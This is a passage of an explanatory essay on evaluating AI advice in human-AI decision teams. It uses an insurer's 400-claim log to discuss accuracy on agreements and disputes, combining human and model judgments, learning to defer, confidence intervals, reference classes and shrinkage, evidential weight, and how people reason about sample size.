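| How often would the AI be right if it decided every claim? | 324 of 400 | 81% |
| How often is the reviewer right without advice? | 300 of 400 | 75% |
| How often is the final decision right? | 330 of 400 | 82.5% |
| When the two agree, how often is the shared answer right? | 252 of 280 | 90% |
| When they disagree, how often is the AI right? | 72 of 120 | 60% |

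A manager considering automating the whole job needs the 81% figure, while one judging the present arrangement needs the 82.5% figure. The reviewer needs the 60% figure whenever the AI has contradicted her.

The 81% is an average over two very different groups of claims:

0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 60% = 81%

Most of the AI's correct answers are on claims that she also got right. As in the earlier example of 100 claims, the AI's overall accuracy is higher than its accuracy in disputes, here by 21 points (81% versus 60%). If she relied on the 81% figure and always deferred to the AI when they disagreed, she would expect to be wrong in about one dispute in five, but she would actually be wrong in two in five.

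The AI's average accuracy on disagreements doesn't show whether its accuracy varies with its confidence score. Suppose the AI's score was high on 60 of the 120 disputed claims and it was right on 45 of those, while on the 60 with lower scores it was right on 27. A reviewer who switched to the AI's answer on every high score and kept her own on every low one would settle 45 + 33 = 78 disputes correctly, the same number she settled correctly in the log using her own judgment. This calculation doesn't address how far to trust a share computed from 60 cases.

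### What to compare team accuracy with

The reviewer's final decisions were right 7.5 percentage points more often than her first judgments, but that gain may not mean the system is a success. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many studies have found such gains mainly because the AI was more accurate than the people. Someone can get such a gain by always accepting the AI's advice, which raises the question of why a person is involved at all. A harder test is whether the person and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone.

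Here the joint decisions were more accurate than the AI alone by 1.5 percentage points, or six claims. All six come from the 50 claims on which she kept her own answer when the AI disagreed, where she was right 28 times and the AI 22 times. Fifty coin tosses would often produce a split that uneven, so the log doesn't show that her involvement improves on the AI's accuracy.

At the other extreme, a reviewer who settled every dispute correctly would get 252 + 120 = 372 claims right, or 93%. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues computed the same kind of ceiling, counting an image as right if either the person or the AI had named it correctly, and found that their participants came close to it. These participants were already good at the task and saw the correct answer after every image. The ceiling is also higher on a yes-or-no task, because one side must be right in every dispute.

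The reviewer and the AI agreed on 28 of the 70 wrong final decisions, so 40% of the mistakes happened on claims where no disagreement would have prompted a second look. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect 0.25 × 0.19 × 400 = 19 shared mistakes. The extra nine suggest that some claims are hard for both.

The same log would be misleading if the reviewer had seen the advice before recording her first judgments. Suppose her "first judgment" on each claim was really her final decision. She would seem to be right 82.5% of the time without help. The 70 switches would look like agreement, leaving 50 disputes, and the AI was right in 22 of these, or 44%. The insurer would conclude that she should overrule the AI whenever they differ, but doing so would bring her accuracy back down to 75%.

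### Combining the two answers by formula

An organization can also use the record to compute a joint answer, without leaving the weighing to the reviewer. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, do this with two inputs: the answer the person gives and the model's calibrated probability for every possible answer. The record supplies a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each answer when each answer is the correct one. If the person has said i, the probability that j is correct is

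P(j) = φ(i | j) × m(j) / Σₖ φ(i | k) × m(k)

Here φ(i | j) is the share of past cases with correct answer j in which the person answered i, and m(j) is the model's probability for j.

Suppose 300 of the 400 claims were valid. The reviewer first said "valid" on 234 of those, or 78%, and on 34 of the 100 invalid claims, or 34%. The AI then gives a new claim an 80% chance of being invalid, and she says "valid". The weight for "not valid" is 0.34 × 0.80 = 0.272 and the weight for "valid" is 0.78 × 0.20 = 0.156, so the chance that the claim is invalid is 0.272 / 0.428, or 64%. If she had said "not valid", the chance would have been 92%. When she says "valid", the combined answer differs from hers only if the AI's probability of "not valid" is above 70%.

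Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs and got fewer errors than either the classifier or the people made alone.

| Photographs | Classifier's errors | People's errors | Combined errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 10 categories | 6.1% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Distorted objects, 16 categories | 11.1% | 10.0% | 6.6% |

When the researchers kept only the model's top answer and dropped its probabilities, the combination did not help on the first set. This is a good reason to log scores as well as answers.

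The researchers report that ten labeled images were enough to fit the method. But a matrix for ten categories has 100 entries, so ten images can't have filled it. Most of the information came from a starting assumption that people are about as accurate as the classifier was in training and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong answers. That assumption probably suits everyday photographs. The method would need many more cases to capture the errors of a reviewer who regularly misjudges one type of claim. The "person" in these tests was a composite, because the researchers randomly picked one of several people's labels for each image.

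The formula assumes that once the correct answer is fixed, the person's answer and the model's probabilities are unrelated. Steyvers and colleagues built a model that drops this assumption. For every possible answer, the person and the AI each have a hidden score, which tends to be higher if the answer is correct:

(person's score, AI's score) ~ Normal(means, spreads, correlation ρ)

The means depend on whether the answer is correct, and ρ is the correlation between the two scores. The AI's scores can be calculated directly from its probabilities, but the person's have to be inferred from her answer and her low, medium or high confidence rating, which are noisy indicators. The method estimates all these quantities from cases with known outcomes, then calculates a probability for each answer in a new case.

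The researchers fitted their model to 28,997 judgments by 145 people on 4,800 distorted images, along with the outputs of five classifiers. The correlation between a person and a classifier was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. Because people and classifiers go wrong on different images, adding a classifier to one person could help more than adding a second person, even if the classifier was less accurate than the second person. This worked only when the person and the classifier were about equally accurate.

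Their results also show how much each item in the log adds to accuracy. On the most distorted images, the full combination was right 74.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 73.8% without the person's confidence and to 70.1% without the AI's confidence. Removing both, along with the correction for errors typical of particular categories, lowered it to 63.6%. So the person's confidence added about one percentage point where people knew the task well.

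*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the model to language models. It takes the perplexity of each option, which is higher when the text is less probable under the language model, and applies a softmax to the negative values. Two options with perplexities of 10 and 11 would get probabilities of 73% and 27%.

### When both rely on the same evidence

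*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the confusion-matrix method counts the same evidence twice when the person and the model both rely on it. Suppose the AI puts the chance that a claim is invalid at 80% because of an odd repair invoice, and the reviewer says "not valid" because of the same invoice. Her answer adds no new information, so the probability should stay at 80%, but the method raises it to 92%.

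They tested this on the distorted photographs that Steyvers and colleagues had used, adjusting one classifier's confidence up and down. The best-calibrated version never gave the most accurate combination. They then simulated people diagnosing skin lesions. The best-calibrated classifier gave the most accurate combination when the simulated person knew only the patient's age, sex and lesion site, none of which the classifier had, but the worst-calibrated one did when both used the same image.

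Kerrigan and colleagues had found that a calibrated classifier combined better with people than badly overconfident or underconfident versions did. The two findings are compatible if rough calibration helps but small further improvements stop mattering once the person and the AI share evidence. An insurer can look for shared evidence in its own log by comparing accuracy on the claims where the reviewer and the AI agree with the accuracy expected if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, a reviewer who is right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 81% of the time would be right on about 93% of the claims where they agree. In the 400 cases, the figure is 90%.

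### Estimating the person's chance of being right

A confusion matrix describes the reviewer's accuracy on all valid claims and on all invalid ones. Ma and colleagues instead estimated a person's chance of being right on each individual case. The task was the income prediction that Zhang and colleagues had used, with five facts about each person. After 20 judgments, the system fitted a set of if-then rules to each participant's answers, and the participant could edit them. For each new case, it found the ten most similar cases with known incomes and used the rules to predict what that participant would have said about them. The estimate is

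chance of being right = (1/10) × Σ [w × correct + (1 − w) × 0.5], with w = 2 / (2 + distance)

where "correct" is 1 if the predicted answer matches the true one and 0 if it doesn't. An identical case has a distance of zero and counts in full, while a very distant one contributes 0.5, the same as a guess. If all ten cases are at a distance of 2 and the rules get eight of them right, the estimate is (8 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25) / 10 = 65%.

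In a test with 30 people, the estimates correlated with actual accuracy at 0.48. In cases where only the person or only the AI was right, comparing the person's estimated chance of being right with the AI's confidence picked the right one 76% of the time. Trusting the AI whenever its confidence was above 70% picked the right one in 67% of these cases.

The next experiment tested three ways of using the estimates, with 289 valid participants and an AI that was right in 70% of cases.

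| What participants saw | Final decisions right |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| Advice with the AI's confidence | 72.0% |
| Advice with both chances of being right | 75.8% |
| Advice at once if the AI was likelier to be right, otherwise only after a first judgment | 76.7% |
| An explanation always, but the advice only if the AI was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Of the three new designs, only the one that varied the order was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence alone. Each person made just 20 assisted decisions, so the differences between the three are too small to rank them. The rules were a substitute for a record of past judgments, which didn't exist yet. With 400 logged first judgments, an insurer could instead look up how well the reviewer did on similar claims.

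### Deciding who should decide

In learning to defer, the system decides before the person has looked at a case whether to answer it or pass it to her. The rule is to defer when

P(person is right | case) ≥ highest P(answer | case)

The training data are past cases, each with its features, the correct answer and the person's answer. The person's answer must be the one they gave before seeing any advice, because people work on deferred cases without advice.

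Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that the leading design of the time, published by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, could imply that a person's chance of being right was above 100%. That design treated "defer" as one more answer in a softmax. If the softmax gives "defer" a value p, the person's implied chance of being right is p / (1 − p), so a value of 0.4 implies 67%, but 0.6 implies 150%. In a test on photographs with a simulated expert, 39.4% of the implied chances were above 100%.

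Verma and Nalisnick gave "defer" its own sigmoid, separate from the other answers, so that its output directly estimates the person's chance of being right and can't exceed 100%. The estimate's expected calibration error was 3.0%, compared with 7.6% for the older design after they capped its values at 100%. They report accuracy comparable to or better than the older design's on tasks that included detecting hate speech and diagnosing skin lesions.

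Unlike combination, deferral requires the system to choose who decides before the reviewer has given her judgment, so it can't use her disagreement or anything that only she can find out. Suppose that on one type of claim the AI is right 80% of the time. The reviewer phones each claimant, and she is right 95% of the time if the claimant answers and 55% if not. Half of them answer, so her average is 75%, and a system that knows only the average never defers. Passing her just the claims where the claimant answers would raise accuracy to 87.5%, but nobody knows which those are until she has called. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that if the person uses information the system cannot observe, even the best deferral rule will usually do worse than one that could use that information.

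Newer work tries to reduce the data that deferral needs. Standard methods require every expert to label the training cases, and they need retraining when the staff changes. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a method that uses a conformal prediction set to list the plausible answers and then chooses the expert who is best at telling them apart. In the paper's tests, this cut the labels needed per expert by up to 91.3% while maintaining accuracy when data were scarce.

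Henrique and Santos use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks an option in changing circumstances and learns from the reward. It estimates the best answer from the case and everyone's opinions, then shows an indicator marking each opinion as one to trust or not. They measure a team's loss from misplaced trust by subtracting the reward it earned from the most it could have earned. At one point per right decision, the team in the 400-case log lost 400 − 330 = 70 points. On data from three earlier studies, the indicator would have earned 10% to 38% more reward than the original participants did. Henrique and Santos have not yet tested whether people who see the indicator would follow it.

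### How a record can mislead

All these figures assume that the verified cases represent the rest. If the insurer had investigated all 120 disputed claims but only a random quarter of the 280 agreed ones, and found the shared answer right on 63 of those 70, the log would hold 190 outcomes. The AI would be right on 135 of them, or 71%, and the reviewer on 111, or 58%, although neither has become less accurate. Counting each verified agreement four times restores the correct totals. The AI's accuracy within each group, 90% on agreed claims and 60% on disputed ones, needs no correction.

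Reweighting fails if some cases have no chance of being checked. If an insurer pays every claim that both the reviewer and the AI call valid, and never looks at those claims again, it will not find out how many were fraudulent. Complaints and tip-offs don't solve this problem, because they bring in unusual cases. The insurer also has to check a small random sample of the paid claims and record which checks were random.

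Deferral widens the gap because when a system decides a case itself, it gets no data on what the person would have said. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies how to learn people's accuracy in this situation, where feedback arrives late and only for some cases. It measures performance by regret (how much worse the deferral choices are than the best available ones) rather than calibration error.

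Sometimes an organization has no independent outcome and treats the final decision as the correct answer. In the 400-case log, team accuracy would then be 100%. The AI would count as right whenever the reviewer ended up agreeing with it, on 280 + 70 = 350 claims, or 87.5%. Its accuracy in disputes would be 70 of 120, or 58%, which looks plausible but only measures how often she switched to its answer. If she always switched, the AI would appear 100% accurate.

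Kerrigan and colleagues offer a better method for cases without verified outcomes. It infers the correct answers, along with the confusion matrix and the model's temperature, from the person's answers and the model's probabilities. It needed more human labels than the ordinary version, but its combined predictions were still more accurate than those of the person or the model alone. However, it relies on the person and the model being independent, so it would have trouble detecting mistakes they share, like the 28 in the log.

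Old entries go out of date when the model changes. If the old version was right on 237 of its 300 entries and the new one on 87 of its 100, the AI's accuracy rose from 79% to 87%, and the pooled figure of 81% for all 400 entries is wrong for both versions. The new model may also make mistakes on different kinds of claims, so that the reviewer's sense of when to overrule it no longer works. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a user study by Bansal and colleagues in which improving the AI made the team less accurate.

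A good log saves much of the work after a model update. The insurer can run the new model on stored claim files that the developers did not use to train it, and compare its answers with the recorded outcomes. The reviewer's first judgments also remain usable, because she made them before seeing any advice. Within a day, the insurer can have new figures for the AI alone, for cases where it agrees with the reviewer, and for cases where they disagree. Only team accuracy has to wait, because nobody knows yet how she will respond to the new advice.

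Team accuracy can also change while the AI stays the same. Suppose that over the next 400 claims the AI and the reviewer's first judgments perform exactly as before, but one embarrassing error by the AI has made her wary. She now switches to the AI's answer on only 20 disputed claims, where the AI is right on 15, and keeps her own on the other 100, where she is right on 43. Her final decisions are right on 252 + 15 + 43 = 310 claims, or 77.5%. A manager who tracked only team accuracy would see a five-point fall and might blame the model. From the log, the manager could see that the AI is still right in 60% of disputes and that the reviewer now switches in 17% of them, down from 58%.

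First judgments can also change. A reviewer who knows that advice is coming may read the file less carefully, or she may gradually learn to judge claims the way the AI does. Either way, her logged accuracy of 75% would no longer reflect how well she would do without the AI. Occasionally giving her a batch of claims without advice would show whether this has happened.

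## What the number of past cases adds to a percentage

An AI that was right in 18 of 20 similar cases has the same 90% record as one that was right in 180 of 200, but the shorter record is much weaker evidence. An AI whose long-run accuracy is 75% will get at least 18 of 20 cases right about one time in eleven, but will practically never get 180 of 200 right.

### Putting an interval around the percentage

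A 95% confidence interval gives a range of long-run accuracies that fit the record. If a designer computed one for every record she collected, about 95% of her intervals would contain the true accuracy. The textbook formula, in which p̂ is the observed share and n the number of cases, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If an AI was right in 18 of 20 past cases, the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval puts its accuracy between 77% and 103%, though accuracy can't exceed 100%. If the AI was right in all 20, the formula gives 100% with no margin of error, though 20 cases can't prove that the AI never fails. The formula fails here because it estimates the effect of chance from the observed share of correct answers, which is itself unreliable in a small sample.

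The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by testing each possible accuracy p in turn. It keeps p if the observed share lies within z standard errors of it, using the standard error that p itself implies:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 70%, for example, leads us to expect 14 right answers in 20, with a standard deviation of 2.05. The observed 18 is 1.95 standard deviations higher, so 70% just stays in. Solving for the two end points gives

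[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, the interval for 18 of 20 is (0.996 ± 0.163)/1.192, or 70% to 97%. For 180 of 200, it is 85% to 93%. Ten times as many cases make the interval about a third as wide, because its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases. In the 400-case log, the AI was right in 27 of its 60 low-score disputes with the reviewer. The interval for that rate is 33% to 58%, which includes 50%, so these cases don't establish whether the AI or the reviewer was more reliable in such disputes.

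Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared these methods on simulated test results in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The textbook formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). They drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, then generated 80,000 sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 right and wrong answers. Even with 100 cases, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals came close to their target at every size, as did a Bayesian method that is about as easy to compute.

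### The chance that the next case is right

The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each possible accuracy is before any results come in. A uniform prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s right answers in n cases, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1, and its average is the chance that the next case is right:

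P(next case right) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

For 18 correct out of 20, the formula gives 19/22, or 86%. For 180 out of 200, it gives 181/202, or 90%. The formula works as if the record contained one extra success and one extra failure, which matter much more among 20 cases than among 200. This adjustment can reverse a ranking. A system that was right in 17 of 20 cases looks slightly better than one that was right in 168 of 200, at 85% against 84%, but their chances of being right on the next case are 82% and 84%.

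The middle 95% of the beta distribution runs from 70% to 97% for the short record and from 85% to 93% for the long one, matching the Wilson intervals to the nearest percentage point. The beta range has a more direct meaning because, given the prior, there is a 95% chance that the true accuracy lies within it. Most people mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

The uniform prior assumes that 5% accuracy is as likely as 95%, which hardly anyone buying an AI would believe. It also matched the way Bowyer and colleagues generated their data, which gave the Bayesian method an advantage. When they generated the data differently, the method still generally did no worse than the textbook formula. They recommend uniform priors partly because a prior that favors some accuracies over others can introduce bias. A designer with data on related cases can use it to choose a less arbitrary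 prior.

If an AI has made no errors in n cases, the rule of three says with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. An AI with error rate e gets n cases in a row right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An AI with 20 right answers out of 20 could therefore still have an error rate of up to about 15%, while 200 out of 200 lowers that limit to about 1.5%. To show an error rate below 1% with the same confidence, a supplier needs about 300 cases without a mistake.

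### Which past cases to count

Someone has to choose the set of similar cases before using any of these formulas. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes an example that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published in 1931. A card from a full pack lies face down, so the chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3 in 13. A closer look shows a mark on its back, and only 1 in 5 of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Both figures are correct for the evidence they are based on, but anyone betting on the card would want the second.

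Hosiasson's bettor knows the exact share among marked cards. An insurer has to estimate the corresponding share from its past cases, and each added detail leaves fewer cases to count. This is the reference class problem in practice. Every case belongs to many classes with different success rates, and nothing in the case determines which class to use. For example, a theft claim with no police report, on which the AI and the reviewer disagree, could be compared with all theft claims, with those that lack a police report, or only with those where the AI and the reviewer also disagreed.

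| Past cases counted | AI right | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 324 of 400 | 81% | 77% to 85% |
| Disputed claims | 72 of 120 | 60% | 51% to 68% |
| Disputed theft claims | 12 of 15 | 80% | 55% to 93% |
| Disputed theft claims with no police report | 2 of 3 | 67% | 21% to 94% |

Moving from all claims to disputed claims is clearly right, because the two intervals are far apart and 120 cases remain. Moving from there to theft disputes is doubtful. The interval for theft disputes includes the 60% for all disputed claims, so the 15 cases don't show that theft is any different. The last row is almost useless.

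A share computed from 15 cases has a standard error of about 12 points. If the AI's true accuracy on theft disputes is within about 12 points of its accuracy on disputes in general, the 60% from the larger class will usually be the better estimate. If the gap is wider, the share from the 15 cases is better. Nobody knows the gap in advance, so it makes sense to use both estimates.

### Borrowing from the larger class

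Statisticians call the compromise shrinkage. It pulls the share in a small class toward the share in its parent class, and pulls harder when the small class has few cases:

estimate = (s + k × m) / (n + k)

Here m is the parent's share and k is the strength of the prior, measured in cases. With m = 60% and k = 20, the prior counts as 12 right answers in 20. The estimate for theft disputes is then (12 + 12)/(15 + 20) = 24/35, or 69%, with a 95% interval of 53% to 83%. If the insurer had 150 theft disputes and the AI had been right in 120 of them, the same prior would lower the estimate only from 80% to 78%. The uniform prior is the special case where m = 50% and k = 2.

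The insurer can estimate k by checking how much the AI's accuracy varies among the small classes. Suppose the 120 disputes fall into eight types of claim with 15 disputes each, and the AI was right on 12, 11, 11, 10, 9, 7, 7 and 5 of them. The average is 9 and the variance of the counts is 6.0. If the AI's true accuracy were 60% on every type, chance alone would produce a variance of about 15 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 3.6. In the beta-binomial model, which assumes that the true accuracies of the types follow a beta distribution around the parent's share, the expected ratio is

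variance of counts / variance from chance = (n + k) / (1 + k)

Setting this equal to 6.0/3.6, or 1.67, with n = 15, gives k = 20. A larger ratio would mean that the types do differ, so k would be smaller and each type's estimate would stay closer to its own record. A ratio of 1 or less would give no sign of a difference, and every estimate would be the parent's 60%.

Eight types are not many for this purpose. Even if the AI were equally accurate on all of them, a ratio of 1.67 or more would turn up by chance about one time in nine. The answer doesn't depend heavily on k, though. The estimate for theft disputes is 72% with k = 10 and 65% with k = 50.

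Bowyer and colleagues use the same model for tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. They average over many values of k rather than picking one, giving more weight to values that predict the counts well. Their starting assumption is that k is about 1, which almost rules out 20, so an insurer using the method would need to allow for larger values.

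### What a single decision requires

A reviewer who has to decide one claim may wonder whether she needs the number of cases at all, once she has a probability that takes it into account. Standard decision theory implies that she doesn't:

1. A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
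2. In a single decision, the result of each option depends on whether this piece of advice is right, and not on the AI's accuracy in other cases.
3. The probability that the advice is right is the average of the AI's possible long-run accuracies, weighted by how likely each one is given the record.
4. So if two records give the same average, every option has the same expected utility under both, and the reviewer should make the same choice.

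Suppose the AI calls a claim valid, and an invalid claim would again cost the company $1,000. If an investigation costs $120, the reviewer should investigate when the chance that the claim is invalid is above 12%. If the AI was right about 18 of 20 similar claims it called valid, that chance is 3/22, or 13.6%, and she should investigate. If it was right about 180 of 200, the chance is 21/202, or 10.4%, and she should pay the claim. The number of cases changes her decision only because it changes the probability. A record of 189 right out of 218 also gives 13.6%, so on this argument she should make the same choice as with 18 of 20, even though the interval is less than half as wide.

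The third premise is arithmetic. The second can fail in practice, for example if the reviewer must defend her decision to an auditor who dislikes short records. But an unpleasant audit is a result of her choice, so she can include it in the utilities. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the first premise.

### How far new results should move the estimate

The number of cases matters more directly once more results come in. Suppose the AI's next three pieces of advice are all wrong. Its chance of being right falls from 86% to 76% if its earlier record was 18 of 20, but only to 85% if it was 189 of 218.

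The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed this property of evidence in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). In his account, new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always increases the "weight" of the argument, meaning the amount of relevant evidence behind it. An estimate can become less precise as weight increases. For example, an AI with 20 right answers out of 20 has a Wilson interval of 84% to 100%. If it gets the next case wrong, the interval widens to 77% to 99%, even though the record now contains more evidence. Keynes thought that weight ought to matter for practical decisions but, as Torsell quotes him, found the question of how it should matter "highly perplexing".

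Later philosophers clarified the role of weight by linking it to how stable a probability is. A probability is resilient if new information would change it little, and the usual reference for this idea is Skyrms's *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity* (1977). *Credal resilience*, a short reference entry, gives the example of someone who already has good evidence that a coin is fair. Four heads in a row would leave their probability of heads close to 50%. If the coin's bias is unknown, a uniform prior also gives 50% at first, but four heads would raise the probability to 5/6, or about 83%.

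James Joyce, in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), separates the balance of the evidence from its weight. The probability itself reflects the balance, while greater weight tends to make beliefs about the underlying chance more concentrated and more stable. As Schwarz explains it, Skyrms goes further and holds that saying it is well confirmed that a coin is fair just means that one's 50% probability for heads is resilient. Schwarz finds this too radical, because he thinks claims about objective chances are real hypotheses that people can test and believe. But he also finds it puzzling that confirmation and resilience should go together. In the beta model they do so automatically, because more cases both narrow the range of likely accuracies and reduce the effect of each new result.

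### When more testing is worth its cost

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximizes expected utility should never turn down free evidence before making a decision. Torsell goes through the proof, which depends on one inequality:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Here f(j, k) is the expected utility of option j if the test gives result k, multiplied by the probability of that result. On the left, the person picks the best option after seeing the result. On the right, they pick one option for all results. Choosing separately for each result can't do worse, and it does better unless the same option is best whatever the test shows. Ramsey (1990) had reached the same conclusion in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note that stayed unpublished for decades after his death in 1930.

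Real tests cost money, and the number of past cases affects whether they are worth it. At the original cost of $150 per investigation, the insurer investigates only when the chance of an invalid claim is above 15%. Records of 18 of 20 and 189 of 218 both put that chance at 13.6%, so for now the insurer pays such claims without checking. It is considering investigating ten of them as a test.

| | 18 of 20 | 189 of 218 |
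|---|---|---|
| Errors in ten cases that would change the policy | 2 or more | 5 or more |
| Chance of that many errors | 39% | under 1% |
| Expected saving on each later claim | $10.93 | $0.02 |

Each test investigation costs $150 and saves an expected $136, so ten of them have a net cost of about $136. The test pays for itself if at least 13 similar claims follow with the short record, but it would take about 6,000 with the long one. The choice on today's claim is the same with either record, but paying for more evidence is justified only with the short one. This fits the reference entry's observation that information is usually worth more when a probability has low resilience.

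### The objection from ambiguity

Many people would still rather act on 189 of 218 than on 18 of 20, even if both give a probability of 86%. A choice Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 makes the objection clearer. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever color wins. If they were following probabilities, they would have to believe that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the second urn, which is impossible. They seem to be avoiding ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probability itself. Defenders of this preference say it is a reasonable response to limited evidence, and that the first premise is therefore wrong.

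Some proposals replace the single probability with a range. Peden (2018) examines the proposal to measure Keynes's weight by the width of that range, and applies it to a puzzle from Karl Popper. An untossed coin and a coin that came up heads in half of a very large number of tosses can both have a 50% probability of heads, so a single number doesn't show how much we learned from the tosses. A range can show this by starting wide and narrowing around 50% as the tosses accumulate.

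One reply is that the bettor can toss a fair coin to decide which color to back in the second urn. This gives them a 50% chance of winning whatever the mixture is, so the second urn is no worse than the first. A defender of ambiguity aversion can answer that once the coin has landed, the bettor again has a bet with an unknown chance of winning.

Another reply is that people who use a range may prefer to avoid free evidence, which looks irrational. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that this can happen because Good's theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision rules it considers. However, the paper also treats the case for imprecise beliefs as compelling, and says that the result depends on how people should plan a series of decisions.

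Expected utility can also explain some of the preference for long records without appealing to ambiguity, because people rarely use an AI only once. Suppose the insurer pays 100 claims on the AI's advice. It expects 13.6 of them to be invalid with either record. But the standard deviation is 7.9 claims with the short record and 4.1 with the long one, because an AI that is worse than it looks will be worse on all 100. A small insurer that couldn't survive a very bad year has good reason to prefer the long record. The argument about single decisions doesn't cover this case, because the amount at stake is the total over many claims.

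### What a larger sample does not fix

Testing more cases doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the insurer tests the AI only on claims settled within a week. The AI is right on 90% of those but only 70% of slower claims, which make up half of the insurer's work, so its real accuracy is 80%. A test with 1,800 right out of 2,000 gives an interval of 89% to 91%. A larger test of the same kind would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 90%.

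The formulas also assume that each case is independent of the others. Suppose the 200 claims behind a 90% record came from 20 storms, with ten claims from each. If the AI misjudges one storm, it may get most of those ten claims wrong. Where c is the number of claims per storm and ρ is the correlation between the AI's results on two claims from the same storm, the record is worth about

n / (1 + (c − 1) × ρ)

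independent cases. With ρ = 0.5 that is 200/5.5, or about 36, and the interval widens from 85–93% to 76–96%. Collecting more claims from the same 20 storms could never make the record worth more than 40 independent cases. The insurer needs claims from other storms. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals that ignored this kind of grouping were too narrow, including Wilson intervals. A standard correction for grouping also failed in small samples, and only the Bayesian model that included the groups stayed accurate at every size.

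Choosing the class after seeing the results causes a different problem. The theft disputes, with 12 of 15 right, had the best record of the eight types. If the AI's true accuracy were 60% on all eight, there would still be a 53% chance that at least one type reached 12 or more. This matters less for a reviewer handling a theft claim, because the claim determined the class. But if a manager searches the log for the AI's best type and automates it because of its 80% record, the AI is likely to do worse than that on new cases. A longer log doesn't remove the danger, because it also lets him search through more and narrower classes. Shrinkage reduces the exaggeration if he estimates k from all the types he looked at, including the unimpressive ones. It is safer to choose the class first and then measure the AI's accuracy on new cases.

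## How people read a percentage with its number of cases

The number of cases behind a percentage matters a lot for judging an AI's long-run accuracy, but usually little for a single decision. For more than half a century, psychologists have studied how people use sample size, mostly with problems about births, coins and surveys rather than AI advice.

### The hospital problem

In 1972 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked participants about a town with two hospitals. The larger has about 45 births a day and the smaller about 15. Half of all babies are boys, but the share varies from day to day. Over a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of the babies were boys. The participants had to say which hospital records more such days.

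The smaller hospital would have more days when over 60% of births were boys, about 55 a year against about 25, because percentages in small samples vary more around 50%. Most participants got this wrong. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people judge how likely a sample is by how closely it resembles the population, and 60% looks equally unlike 50% in either hospital. They also found that people's typical estimate of the chance that a 50–50 process comes out between 45% and 55% was about one in five, whether the sample was 10, 100 or 1,000. The true chances are about 25%, 73% and over 99%.

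Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1997) argue in *Intuitions About Sample Size* that people do know by instinct that more observations make a conclusion surer. They quote the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, who proved the first law of large numbers and thought that even "the stupidest man" knew this. But they think the instinct covers only how close one sample is likely to be to the truth. The hospital problem is harder because it is about how much the results of 365 samples vary. In an easier version, people judge which hospital is more likely to find more than 60% boys on one day.

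Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer collected 35 studies that offered three possible answers. In the 29 that asked about many samples, the median share of correct answers was 33%, which is what guessing would give. In the six that asked about a single sample, it was 76%. The single-sample figure comes from only six studies, and researchers had designed almost none of the 35 to test the difference between the two kinds of question. Another experiment, which Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer left out of the count because it compared three sample sizes, found no such difference.

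One explanation for the gap is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *How do students reason about statistical sampling with computer simulations?* (Gok and Goldstone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people who had worked on a problem about many averages later remembered it as a problem about one sample. When other researchers asked adults to draw how averages vary from sample to sample, the adults drew what looked like a single sample.

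Both kinds of question come up with AI records. A reviewer who wonders which of two records is closer to the AI's true accuracy needs only Bernoulli's instinct. A manager who compares the AI's monthly accuracy across 50 branch offices faces the hospital problem. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time everywhere. It will score 90% or better in about one month out of five at an office with 20 claims a month, and almost never at an office with 200. Small offices will therefore fill most of the top and bottom places in the manager's ranking, and he may look for reasons that don't exist.

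### Strength and weight

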